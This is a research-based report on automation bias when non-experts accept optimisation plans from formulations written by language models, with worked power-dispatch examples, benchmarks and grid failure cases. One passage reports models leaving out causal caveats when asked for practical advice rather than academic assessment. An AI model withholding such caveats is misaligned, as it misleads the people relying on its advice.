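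Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants in their second experiment a 30-second limit for each puzzle, and in their third they tested payment for correct answers and immediate feedback on 450 people, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Faulty answers reduced accuracy in all of these conditions. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept them, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to.

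Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds with simple addition. People who skip a check that easy seem unlikely to work through a page of constraints, although a professional approving a real schedule has far more reason to try.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Researchers have few long-term studies and little access to data on how people use these systems in practice. The effect is well established, but researchers cannot apply a percentage measured in a clinic or a puzzle experiment to a grid control room.

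### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate at once. None of the experiments above involved a solver, so the predictions below about people who use solvers are inferences.

**Saving effort.** The Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A planner would therefore probably check the figures beside the plan, such as the total cost, and skip those in another document, such as the line's rating. To reject the plan, the planner would also have to find the fault or make a schedule by hand, while approving it may take one click.

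**Deference to a superior system.** In the same experiment, people who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer errors. In the cockpit study, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both types. Aviation Today reports Skitka's view that people may treat a computer as an authority, and may make less effort when they share a task with it, as they do with a human teammate.

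Users have good reason to trust a solver, because it is better than any person at finding the best plan for a given formulation. But they may extend that trust to the formulation itself, which a language model wrote. They may also misread warning signs, because they expect an optimiser to find plans they would not have thought of. A dispatcher who sees plant B switched off completely, for example, might take it for a clever saving.

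If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about divided attention, users will check least when they are busiest. In a control room, that is likely to be during a heatwave or a storm, when demand is high or equipment has failed. A missing limit is also most likely to matter in these conditions, so users will have less time to check when checking is more important.

Many authors suspect that confident, well-written text makes people more trusting, but there is little evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible and says that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed people evaluating chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. The study was largely qualitative, so it cannot show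 how large the effect is.

There is better evidence that language models leave out caveats when asked for practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed out this problem in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice on the same statistics. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caveat in 71% to 100% of cases.

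Okumura did not test optimisation, but if the pattern carries over, a manager who asks "what should we run tomorrow?" will be told less about the formulation's assumptions than a researcher who asks for a critique of it. The manager is also less able to supply the missing caveats.

Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust before the first wrong one, and the Safety Report notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The PSQH article cites research in which people became less likely to question automation once they thought it was reliable at least 70% of the time. By that standard, people would quickly come to trust many current language models on ordinary requests.

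A run of good plans is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels to a solver user. If each new request has a 10% chance of producing a faulty plan, the chance of 30 good plans in a row is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so such a run only just rules out a fault rate of 10%. This calculation assumes that the user would recognise a faulty plan, and it does not apply to one piece of code run on 30 similar nights.

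The experiments included far more errors than a good system makes today. The advice was wrong 12% of the time in the cockpit study, 30% in the later mammograms and 50% for the misled physicians. In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests, about 2% of the strongest model's "optimal" answers were wrong. Fewer errors mean less harm overall, but people who almost never see an error have less reason to keep checking, so they may be more likely to accept one when it occurs.

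### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore automated advice that would have helped them. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for a related pattern. People who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster they could choose instead.

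In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access may have relied on it too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, calls the results "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration".

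The physicians with access to the model would apparently have done better by copying its answers. Some of them may have dismissed good suggestions. Others may have asked poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did, which would suggest a lack of skill rather than a lack of trust.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit. The physicians who had the most to gain from the advice were therefore also exposed to its errors, and a manager with no training in optimisation is in much the same position.

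Training may help people use good advice without helping them much to resist bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models after training in AI. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had received such training and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

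Under-reliance can also waste money in optimisation. If a dispatcher catches one faulty schedule, they might go back to a cautious manual rule that runs plant B at full capacity. This keeps the power line safe, but at a demand of 100 MW it costs $3,800 an hour, while the correct optimised plan costs $2,900. The city therefore spends an extra $900 an hour because the dispatcher distrusts the system. Telling users to trust the system less could reduce over-reliance but increase losses like this one.

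### When not checking is reasonable

Accepting advice without checking it is not always a bias. Most people do not check a calculator, and they are right not to. Checking makes sense when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

```
p × d × L > c

p = probability that the answer is wrong
d = probability that the check detects a wrong answer
L = loss from acting on a wrong answer
c = cost of the check
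```

Suppose a manager uses a language model to plan an order of office supplies. The plan has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would detect half of all errors, a bad order would waste $500, and the check would take $30 of staff time. The check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, so it is not worth doing. If the same error rate applied to a schedule that could cause $1 million of damage, the check would prevent an average loss of $10,000. (A fuller calculation would also subtract the cost of false alarms.)

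In the cockpit experiment, the average student using the aid made about 11 fewer errors on the 88 events with correct prompts and about six more on the other 12. Relying on the aid was worthwhile if all errors were equally serious, but students would have been better off without it if the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. The total score counts every error equally, so it cannot show whether the aid was worth using when some errors are more serious than others.

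Relying on answers without checking them is therefore justified only if errors are rare and do little harm. With a generated formulation, the user often does not know whether errors are rare. A benchmark average is of little use in judging one particular request, because silent failures cluster in certain kinds of problem. Experience is also a poor guide, because some errors go unnoticed for a long time. An office manager will notice when the wrong supplies arrive, but a dispatcher may learn of a missing limit only when it first matters.

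An error may also do more than average damage, because a solver tends to pick solutions that a missing constraint would have ruled out. Skipping the check can be reasonable for a planner, who saves an hour, but still be a bad choice overall, because the customers are the ones who may lose their electricity.

If a company runs the same formulation every day, a single fault can affect hundreds of plans, but a careful review of the formulation covers all of them. A $3,000 review comes to $10 per plan over 300 days. The review has to be repeated when the formulation or the conditions change, but checking a formulation before regular use will often be worthwhile even if checking each day's plan in the same depth would not.

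If a non-expert cannot read the formulation, d is close to zero for many kinds of error, and checking the plan themselves is a waste of time however large the possible loss. But the expected loss from using the plan unchecked, p × L, is just as large as before. The non-expert may reasonably skip their own check, but that doesn't show the plan is safe to use, and they still have to decide whether to pay for a check by someone who can read the formulation.

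## People working with generated code and optimisation tools

No published experiment appears to have measured how often non-experts accept a faulty optimisation formulation written by a language model, so the warnings from the NED-Tree team and Zhou and colleagues remain untested. Several closely related studies have looked at beginners reading generated code, business staff checking generated analyses, and people using solvers whose formulation they could not see. Most of these studies had fewer than 70 participants.

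### What a direct experiment would have to measure

The participants would need to know the business or the grid but not optimisation. Each would receive plans from generated formulations, some correct and some with a known silent failure, and decide whether to carry out each plan. The facts needed to spot each fault, such as a line's rating, should be available somewhere, as they would be at work.

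The researchers would have to count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. Suppose 5% of plans are faulty, and reviewers accept 70% of the faulty plans and 90% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would reject 15 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Of the plans they accepted, 3.9% would still be faulty, compared with 5% of all the plans.

Researchers could not tell from acceptance rates alone whether reviewers neglected to check the formulation or were unable to judge it. To find out, they could tell a second group that every plan contains a fault and ask them to find it. If that group finds the faults, the first group's problem was neglect, and reminders might help. If it does not, the review needs someone with other skills.

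The NED-Tree team's conjecture that people are more likely to trust code that runs needs its own test. Researchers could show all participants the same wrong plan and vary only the signs of whether the code worked, such as the word "optimal" or a record of earlier crashes.

### Checking generated analyses and code

In the study closest to this design, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited 10 people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. A language model, Llama 3.1, had written the code for these analyses and a plain-language explanation of it. Participants saw only the explanation, which Virk and Liu had corrected by hand wherever it did not match the code.

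Virk and Liu tried to rule out complacency. They warned participants in a highlighted note on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, required them to restate its method in their own words, and paid the three best reviewers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

One of the eight tasks was an optimisation problem in which the goal was to maximise sales by setting the factors that drive them within reasonable ranges. The generated solution treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could choose, which in a formulation would be a variable error. It also kept every factor within its historical range, which ruled out spending more on advertising than before. All ten participants missed this restriction, although questioning it requires no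 mathematics.

Participants noticed wrong statements more often than missing ones. In the task of adding variables that might help predict sales, for example, nobody named the variables the AI had left out. A grid planner reading a fluent explanation of the dispatch formulation might similarly overlook a missing line limit.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu changed the layout of the explanations. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this. When the explanation was a list of separate steps, eight of nine noticed, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. A clear layout may help people see a simple flaw, and extra technical detail may distract them from it, but groups of nine are too small to confirm either effect.

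The participants had warnings and a reason to look, so their failures suggest limited ability more than neglect. But every task contained a flaw, so the study cannot show how often they would have rejected a correct analysis. They also had little at stake and no experience with the fictional company.

Some training in programming does not solve the problem. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory course. For each task, students read a description of what a short function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code generated by Code Llama, an older model, and predicted what it would return. Half of the code was faulty, and students were told it might be. Students got all three predictions right from the description in 95 of 160 tasks (59%), but from the code in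 only 52 (32.5%).

Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. Only three said they had assumed the code was correct. Zi and colleagues attribute the pattern to automation bias. But 18 students reported Python features they did not know, and someone who cannot follow a line of code may reasonably guess that it does what it is supposed to do. In either case, the student reports what the code is meant to do. A planner could make the same mistake if the comment beside a constraint says "line from plant A" but the code applies the limit to plant B.

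More experienced users seem to trust selectively. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people repairing database queries, participants rated language models highly but trusted them more on tasks they considered manageable. One participant used the model "without doubt" for syntax questions after seeing it succeed repeatedly. Trusting a model this way is reasonable for syntax, where a mistake usually produces an error message, but not for checking whether constraints are missing.

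Concern about misplaced confidence in generated code goes back to the first coding assistants. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks in 2022. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, who had 58 students write a program in C, found a much smaller effect on security. Both assistants are long out of date, so the error rates are a poor guide to current tools. But better models may not close the gap between users' confidence and the quality of the code, because that gap also depends on how well users can judge the code.

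### Using a solver without seeing the formulation

Before language models began writing formulations, researchers had hardly studied trust in solvers. One exception is *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments on routes for electricians visiting customers. Half of the participants in each were non-experts. In the first, 28 people compared a good solver with a poor one whose plans were 30% worse. In some trials, the screen also showed the solver's intermediate plans, with a line that fell as the total distance decreased.

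Without this display, five of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one. With it, 13 did, including six experts. One participant said the falling line "convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly". These results give some experimental support to the conjecture that signs that a solver is running smoothly encourage misplaced trust. However, they concern inferior plans for a correctly formulated problem, not plans for the wrong problem.

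The second experiment had three groups of ten people. The first could only look at the plans, the second could change a route and see the new distance, and the third could do this and also had a button that re-optimised one electrician's visits. Five people in the first group trusted the good solver less than one whose plans were 15% worse, compared with none in the third. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend letting users alter the plans they receive.

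This remedy could backfire when a constraint is missing. The dispatch code without the line limit takes 100 MW from plant A at $2,000 an hour. If the planner moves 10 MW to plant B, the cost rises to $2,300, and moving more raises it further. Participants in the experiment said they trusted a solver more after trying and failing to beat it. The planner might also come to trust the solver more, even though its plan is unbeatable only because it breaks the line limit that the code omits.

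Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, observed people stating constraints in ordinary language to their meeting scheduler, MeetMate. A language model turns each preference the user types into a short piece of Python code, and a search finds the times that best satisfy all the preferences. Ten people used MeetMate to arrange meetings at a fictional company. The model, a version of GPT-3, made 14 errors during the sessions. Six were logic errors in the code, such as accepting times before 11am when the user had asked for a meeting after 11am.

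In one session, the code for "within 24 hours" had the inequality reversed. The participant noticed the odd suggestion but assumed that the system was counting the 24 hours differently. When the system did not meet another participant's request, that person wondered whether they had asked wrongly and tried different words. Three of the ten participants overlooked the short explanations that came with the suggestions. Lawless and colleagues note that participants had too little information to trace the errors because they could not see the code or the list of constraints.

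The study was exploratory and reports no success rates. But a meeting is one of the easiest plans to check, since anyone who asked for the afternoon can see that the calendar shows 9am. In a schedule for 50 power plants, a reversed inequality might only change some of the numbers, and a planner who was similarly ready to find explanations could find far more of them.

Other tools do explain the formulation, at least when it fails visibly. Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023), in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*, tested OptiChat, a chatbot for formulations that no plan can satisfy. It uses the solver to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints and describes the conflict in plain language. For the dispatch example at 140 MW, the set would contain the demand, the line limit and plant B's capacity, and relaxing any one of them enough would make a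 plan possible. Eight inexperienced users worked on 20 such formulations and seven experienced users on 38, and both groups found the chatbot helpful. Both groups already knew that something was wrong, unlike users facing a silent failure. The later evaluation in *OptiChat* (2025) had 29 participants, all with at least a year's experience in optimisation, so it adds no evidence about people new to the field.

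Students learning optimisation fall between non-experts and specialists. *Teaching Applied Optimization with Large Language Models* describes a 2023 course at Carnegie Mellon University in which 66 master's students used ChatGPT with OptiGuide, a tool for revising formulations written by people. The instructor, who had previously spent 5 to 10 hours a semester answering questions about Python and Gurobi, received none. Formulations improved slightly, but students sometimes presented details they did not fully understand. Their analysis of the results did not improve, because they spent the time they saved on other things.

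The teachers also tested OptiGuide 50 times under each of three conditions, using a supply-network formulation published by Gurobi. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| What the tool received | Answers returned | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's code alone | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Code with comments | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Prompts with example questions and answers | 50 | 50 | 0 |

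Adding comments cut the number of runs without an answer from 26 to 10 but more than doubled the number of wrong answers. The test covers one formulation and old versions of ChatGPT, but it illustrates how a tool can seem more dependable to users while returning more silent errors.

In a survey nine months after the course, the 15 former students who replied rated ChatGPT above themselves for coding (4.2 against 3.9 out of 5) but below themselves for formulation (3.0 against 3.7). They had apparently learned where ChatGPT was weak. They had also spent a semester studying formulations and earned marks for assessing its answers critically.

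A user without that background may not know what to look for. In Timefold's *I vibe-coded an optimization model and my colleagues found all the holes*, an employee of the scheduling-software company recalls having AI write an optimisation model and boasting about it to colleagues. Within about five minutes, the experts among them began pointing out serious problems. This is a single anecdote, without details of the faults, from a company that sells optimisation expertise. If that speed is typical, however, asking a specialist for a first look at a simple model would take little of their time.

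### When a novice's work looks like an expert's

The Timefold employee's colleagues knew that he was not a specialist, but an approver who receives a well-organised formulation from a stranger might assume that its author understands it. A large trial suggests that this assumption has become unsafe, although the trial used a marketing task rather than an optimisation one.

Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, asked 1,053 first-year university students how to get more alumni to know about and use the university's merchandise shop. Students had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice. Each class had access to ChatGPT, short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Master's students then scored the advice from 1 to 5 and did not have to establish whether it would work.

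ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points, from about 2.1 without either form of help, and brought the advice closer to three experts' recommendations. After the researchers adjusted for the number and variety of ideas, the coherence of the argument and features of the writing, an effect of 0.36 points remained. They conclude that ChatGPT improved the substance as well as the presentation. This is plausible, but the remaining effect could include qualities of style that they did not measure.

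Polish can therefore still indicate a good document, but it is weaker evidence of a competent author. Asirvatham and colleagues cannot say whether the students learned anything from the advice they handed in. This may not matter for a routine recommendation, but it does for an optimisation formulation, because someone has to explain later why a constraint is there and recognise when it no longer fits.

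Students with the causal training more often stated the conditions under which their advice might fail. Raters tended to give such answers lower marks, and also marked down answers that departed from the usual ones. An approver with similar tastes would favour a formulation that resembles a textbook dispatch problem over one with a list of caveats and an odd extra constraint, which in the example might be the line limit.

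The trial had 1,053 participants, but the researchers assigned 13 whole classes to the four conditions instead of assigning students individually, which makes the results less precise. Several of the researchers have worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### How often people get their own models wrong

Generated formulations should be compared with what people would otherwise use, which for many managers is a spreadsheet. Raymond Panko, who studied spreadsheet errors for decades, compiled audits of spreadsheets in real use and reported errors in roughly nine out of ten. Even someone careful enough to get each formula right 99% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of making at least one mistake in 100 formulas, assuming mistakes are independent.

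This figure is not directly comparable with the one in Li, Guo and colleagues' review, which found errors in a third of generated outputs. An audit counts any error in a large spreadsheet, including harmless ones, while the language models were solving short, clearly stated problems. No study appears to have given specialists and language models the same realistic requests and compared how many faulty formulations remained at the end.

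Specialists make mistakes as well. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks can mark a correct formulation as wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Specialists' first drafts may also miss the real problem. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for work or research, and found that initial requests are often vague or contradictory. The developers described returning repeatedly to the people who made the request, with revised formulations and new questions. A fair comparison would therefore set the specialist's final version, revised after the client's objections, against the generated version that a non-expert would actually use.

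By that standard, a generated formulation could easily be better than a stock manager's old spreadsheet. But the kind of error matters as well as the number. A spreadsheet that only adds up the cost of the manager's own plan can safely omit a capacity limit that the manager remembers. A solver's formulation must include the limit, because the solver chooses the plan.

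## Uses in power grids and supply chains, and the cost of a wrong model

How much checking a generated formulation deserves depends on what people do with the answer. A missing limit can do great harm if a control room carries out the plan, but it does little if a planner only wanted a rough figure. In one of the few documented uses in a working business, a language model makes only small changes to a formulation that specialists wrote.

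### "What if" questions at Microsoft

Microsoft has to decide which servers to send to which data centre, when, and from which supplier. Its specialists formulated this decision as a mixed-integer program, which Gurobi solved every hour using about 500 MB of data, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023). Planners who know the business but not optimisation confirm or override the plan. To find out what a change would cost, they had to ask the engineers, and one question could occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

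The team built OptiGuide, the tool that students later used in the Carnegie Mellon course, to answer such questions. In their example, a coffee company has three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops, and a user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide sends the language model this question, together with similar questions that have already been paired with correct code. The language model returns a line of code that constrains that shipment to zero. If the code passes a validity check, the solver finds the best plan under the extra constraint, and the language model explains the change in cost in plain English.

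Having a language model add one constraint is much less risky than having it generate a whole formulation. The specialists' constraints stay in place, so any plan the solver finds still obeys them. If the model blocked the wrong route, the planner would get the answer to a different question, but the company could still carry out the plan. Adding a constraint can never make the best plan cheaper, so a lower cost would show that the code had changed something else. A specialist can also review one added line much faster than a page of code.

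Some questions loosen a constraint instead. In the dispatch example, a planner might ask what would happen if the line from plant A could carry 90 MW. The answer is 90 MW from A and 10 MW from B, at $2,300 an hour. This helps the planner decide whether to upgrade the line, but operators should not run the plan on the existing line. Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* that Microsoft uses a modified plan only for comparison with the existing one.

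In tests on five supply-chain and routing problems, GPT-4 scored 93% when the prompt included examples of the same type of question. It scored 80% to 84% with ten examples of other types, and 59% with no examples. GPT-4 had to answer every question in a group, usually 10 to 30, to get credit for any. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report about 90% accuracy in production, where the tool supports only the most common questions. They estimate that it saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating plans.

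At 90% accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions a day would get about one wrong answer a day. Some of these errors would be silent. Li, Mellou and colleagues saw code that ran without errors but was wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong name. Other errors would come from ambiguous questions. "Can we dock this fifteen days earlier?" could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. A wrong answer takes effect only if the planner acts on it, for example by closing a warehouse because the reported cost was too low.

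Microsoft's *OptiGuide* page lists these questions as a production use and more ambitious work, such as interactive algorithm design, as longer-term research. Simchi-Levi and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that language models could formulate models of simple supply chains but could not reliably do so for complex industrial ones, and that nobody yet had suitable tools to validate a complete generated model. Language models have improved a good deal since then, but the advice to newcomers to begin with repetitive, low-risk tasks still seems sound.

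They also describe a use that falls between the two. A storm closes a factory for seven days, and the planner asks for a new plan that avoids the factory. The formulation may change as little as it does for a "what if" question, but the company intends to carry out the new plan.

### What power companies use and what researchers have tried

Grid operators' public announcements about AI mostly concern documents and data. In April 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, announced a project with Google to speed up its review of applications to connect new power plants. That July, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator would test generative AI software for processing reports of equipment outages. No operator appears to have announced using a language model to write the optimisation formulation behind its generation schedule.

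*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) describes a system for unit commitment, the problem of deciding in advance which power plants to switch on and how much each should produce. GPT-4 first extracts every plant's capacity, costs and limits from a written description. A program checks that the data are complete and consistent, for instance that no plant's minimum output exceeds its maximum. GPT-4 then follows a standard template to write the formulation and code. After the solver finishes, the system compares the schedule with the request. If it finds a fault, it sends GPT-4 the details and lets it try again, up to five times.

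The team reports 100% success on its test scenarios, which were artificial problems with 3 to 100 plants. It measured quality by the optimality gap, the difference between the best plan found so far and the best that might still exist. Like an optimal status, a small gap does not show that the formulation is right. The team also verified that the schedules obeyed the original constraints. This check would catch a missing limit that a schedule broke, but not a rule that the written description left out or an unnecessary constraint that made the schedule more expensive.

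*Generative AI-Assisted Risk Assessment and Planning for Distribution Networks*, a paper by Li, Yang and Liu from a 2026 IEEE conference, deals with longer-term planning. The team uses language models to convert equipment records into data, diagnose problems in local networks, and write the formulation and code for upgrades. They count generated code as accurate if the solver runs it successfully. By this measure, 90% of programs for the smallest networks succeeded at the first attempt, and 90% of those for the largest succeeded after repairs. Programs that still crash after five repairs go to an engineer, as do infeasible formulations. The team also simulates the resulting upgrades. The simulation can reveal an overloaded line, but not whether a cheaper upgrade would have been enough.

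Converting the records is another source of error. The team counted a conversion as accurate if its values were within 5% of the true ones. Between 70% and 100% of conversions met this standard, depending on the network and the type of record. Even a perfect formulation would give a bad plan if it used an inaccurate conversion.

The second paper, *LLM-driven Hyperparameter Optimization Framework for Capacity Expansion Planning Models*, by Lopez, Newlun and colleagues, does not let the language model write or change the formulation. Their team at Sandia National Laboratories in the US let GPT-5 adjust the settings of an existing tool for planning power plants and storage. GPT-5 chose which years between 2024 and 2040 the tool should simulate, settling on every second year. People then checked that the simplified plans were physically feasible. The team calls this an early demonstration. Like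 OptiGuide, this approach limits what the language model can get wrong, but a poor choice of years could still hide a shortage in a year the tool skips.

### Accuracy on power problems

The most relevant test is *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which covers optimal power flow. This problem adds voltages and the physical laws that determine how power flows through a network to economic dispatch. Four power-system experts prepared 121 requests to change a standard formulation. Some requests gave the new numbers, while others only described a situation. Some also required new constraints, objectives or types of decision. A program passed if it reproduced the reference cost. The table gives the range across six language models that had examples in their prompts.

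| What the request requires | Example | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change stated numbers | Raise demand at one point by 10% | 36 | 33% to 94% |
| Change stated numbers and the structure | Also require the grid to survive any single failure | 29 | 0% to 38% |
| Infer which values change | Plan for a heatwave that makes power lines sag | 30 | 0% to 7% |
| Infer values and change the structure | Plan for a heatwave and choose which lines to switch off | 26 | 0% |

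Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 both scored 94% in the first row. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but much of its code did not run, which a user would have noticed. When Shen and colleagues added reference code and guidelines for turning descriptions into numbers, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 23% to 27% of the tests in each of the last two rows. Because stronger models have come out since and each row contains few tests, the results are better evidence of which requests are hard than of today's failure rates.

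A planner might ask a language model to plan for a heatwave that reduces the safe limit of the line from plant A to 60 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, the correct plan is then 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, which costs $3,200 an hour. Code that keeps the normal limit of 70 MW returns the usual plan, which costs $2,900 an hour but overloads the line by 10 MW.

Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, test a related skill, writing programs that analyse a grid. Their benchmark, PowerCodeBench, contains 2,000 tasks, such as finding the most heavily loaded line after another line fails. Four mid-priced commercial models got 4% to 24% right at the first attempt. Many of the failures were calls to functions that do not exist, which stop a program with an error. With relevant documentation and up to three rounds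 of repair, the same models reached 52% to 64%, and the best open-weight model reached 69%. Some of the repairs were triggered by a notice that the answer was wrong, which a user would not have without an independent way to check it.

The team also audited 610 programs that had produced the right number. They estimate that about 82% of such programs had carried out the requested analysis. The rest had used the wrong network or solver, skipped a requested change, or read the wrong column of results. ProOPF also compares only numbers, so its pass rates may be too high.

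Asking a language model for the plan directly, without a solver, is not a good alternative. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, tried this on optimal power flow with small and medium-sized open models. The models' answers satisfied about 55% to 60% of the constraints. On a network with 14 connection points, one model kept every generator within its limits, but its answers passed only 7.5% of the checks that power flowing into and out of each point balanced.

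### Constraints that are easily left out

Hu, Zhao and Yue warn that prompts for unit commitment often lead to missing or wrongly specified constraints. The table lists the constraints that matter most in power grids, then three from supply chains.

| Constraint | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Spare capacity that can respond quickly | Nothing is available when demand exceeds the forecast |
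| Ramp rates | Gradual changes in a plant's output | The schedule demands jumps that the plant can't make |
| Minimum running and resting times | A plant stays on or off for several hours | A large plant starts up for a single hour |
| Network limits | Lines and voltages stay within safe ranges | Cheap power from far away overloads a line |
| Survival of one failure | The grid keeps working if any one line or plant fails | The plan works until something breaks |
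| Lead times | Orders go out well before the stock is needed | The plan relies on a delivery that can't arrive in time |
| Shelf life | Goods sell before they expire | A bulk discount leads to a warehouse of spoiled food |
| Minimum orders | Suppliers only accept orders above a certain size | The supplier rejects the order |

A plan that breaks one of these rules can look normal. Suppose demand in the dispatch example is 80, 100 and 120 MW over three hours. Without a ramp limit, the solver sets plant B to 10, 30 and 50 MW, and the three hours cost $8,700. If B can only increase its output by 10 MW an hour, it will reach 20 MW in the second hour and 30 MW in the third, leaving the city short by 10 MW and then 20 MW. The correct plan starts B at 30 MW and raises it to 40 and then 50 MW, for $9,600. Each hour of the faulty plan is acceptable on its own, so the problem is visible only to someone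 who compares one hour with the next.

The single-failure rule, which engineers call N-1, is even easier to miss. Suppose the line from plant A consists of two parallel circuits rated at 70 MW each. The operator limits the total to 70 MW so that either circuit can take over if the other fails. A language model that reads the equipment list might add the two ratings and set the limit at 140 MW. The solver would then take all 100 MW from plant A at $2,000 an hour, and neither circuit would be overloaded while both were working. The plan might run safely for months, until one circuit fails and the other has to carry 100 MW.

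### When planning software has failed

Two well-documented cases show what faulty planning software can contribute to. Neither involved a language model.

In August 2020, California's grid operator cut off about 490,000 customers on one evening and about 320,000 on the next, in rotating outages of up to two and a half hours. In their official analysis, published in January 2021, the operator and two state agencies attributed the outages to an extreme heatwave, inadequate planning for new capacity, and practices in the day-ahead market. Electricity buyers had scheduled less power for the next day than their customers would need, so California appeared to have power to spare for export. A second optimisation run, based on the operator's own demand forecast, should have exposed the gap, but an earlier change to the market software unintentionally hid it, and the results overstated the exports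 the grid could support.

The software ran and produced schedules, so this was a kind of silent failure. The fault mattered most in a heatwave, when there was no spare power to make up for it. The analysis includes no estimate of how many customers would have kept power if the software had worked properly, and the heatwave might well have caused shortages anyway.

The other case is from school transport. In August 2023, the public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, introduced bus routes that the company AlphaRoute had designed with optimisation software, because it was short of drivers. On the first day of term, some children did not get home until nearly 10pm, and the district cancelled about a week of classes. Drivers said the schedules left too little time between stops. A route that takes 40 minutes on a map can take much longer when young children have to find an unfamiliar bus.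 The failure was obvious within hours and the district could change the routes, but it had introduced them all on the same day.

### What can still stop a bad schedule

A next-day generation schedule passes through several other systems before it affects customers. The operator usually runs a separate reliability study the day before. On the day, software estimates the state of the grid from measurements and simulates the failure of each important line or plant. The operator also adjusts plant output every few minutes, and relays disconnect equipment that is about to be damaged.

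Safeguards on a power grid differ in what they can do about a faulty schedule. If a schedule overloads a line, the failure tests will probably detect it, and operators can shift production to another plant. But if the schedule leaves off a plant that needs twelve hours to start, operators who discover the mistake at noon can't get power from that plant by 6pm. Relays protect the equipment, but they may cut off power to the city to do so.

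A safeguard also needs to be independent of what it checks. If the scheduling program and the failure tests take the line's rating from the same faulty database, both will accept the same overload.

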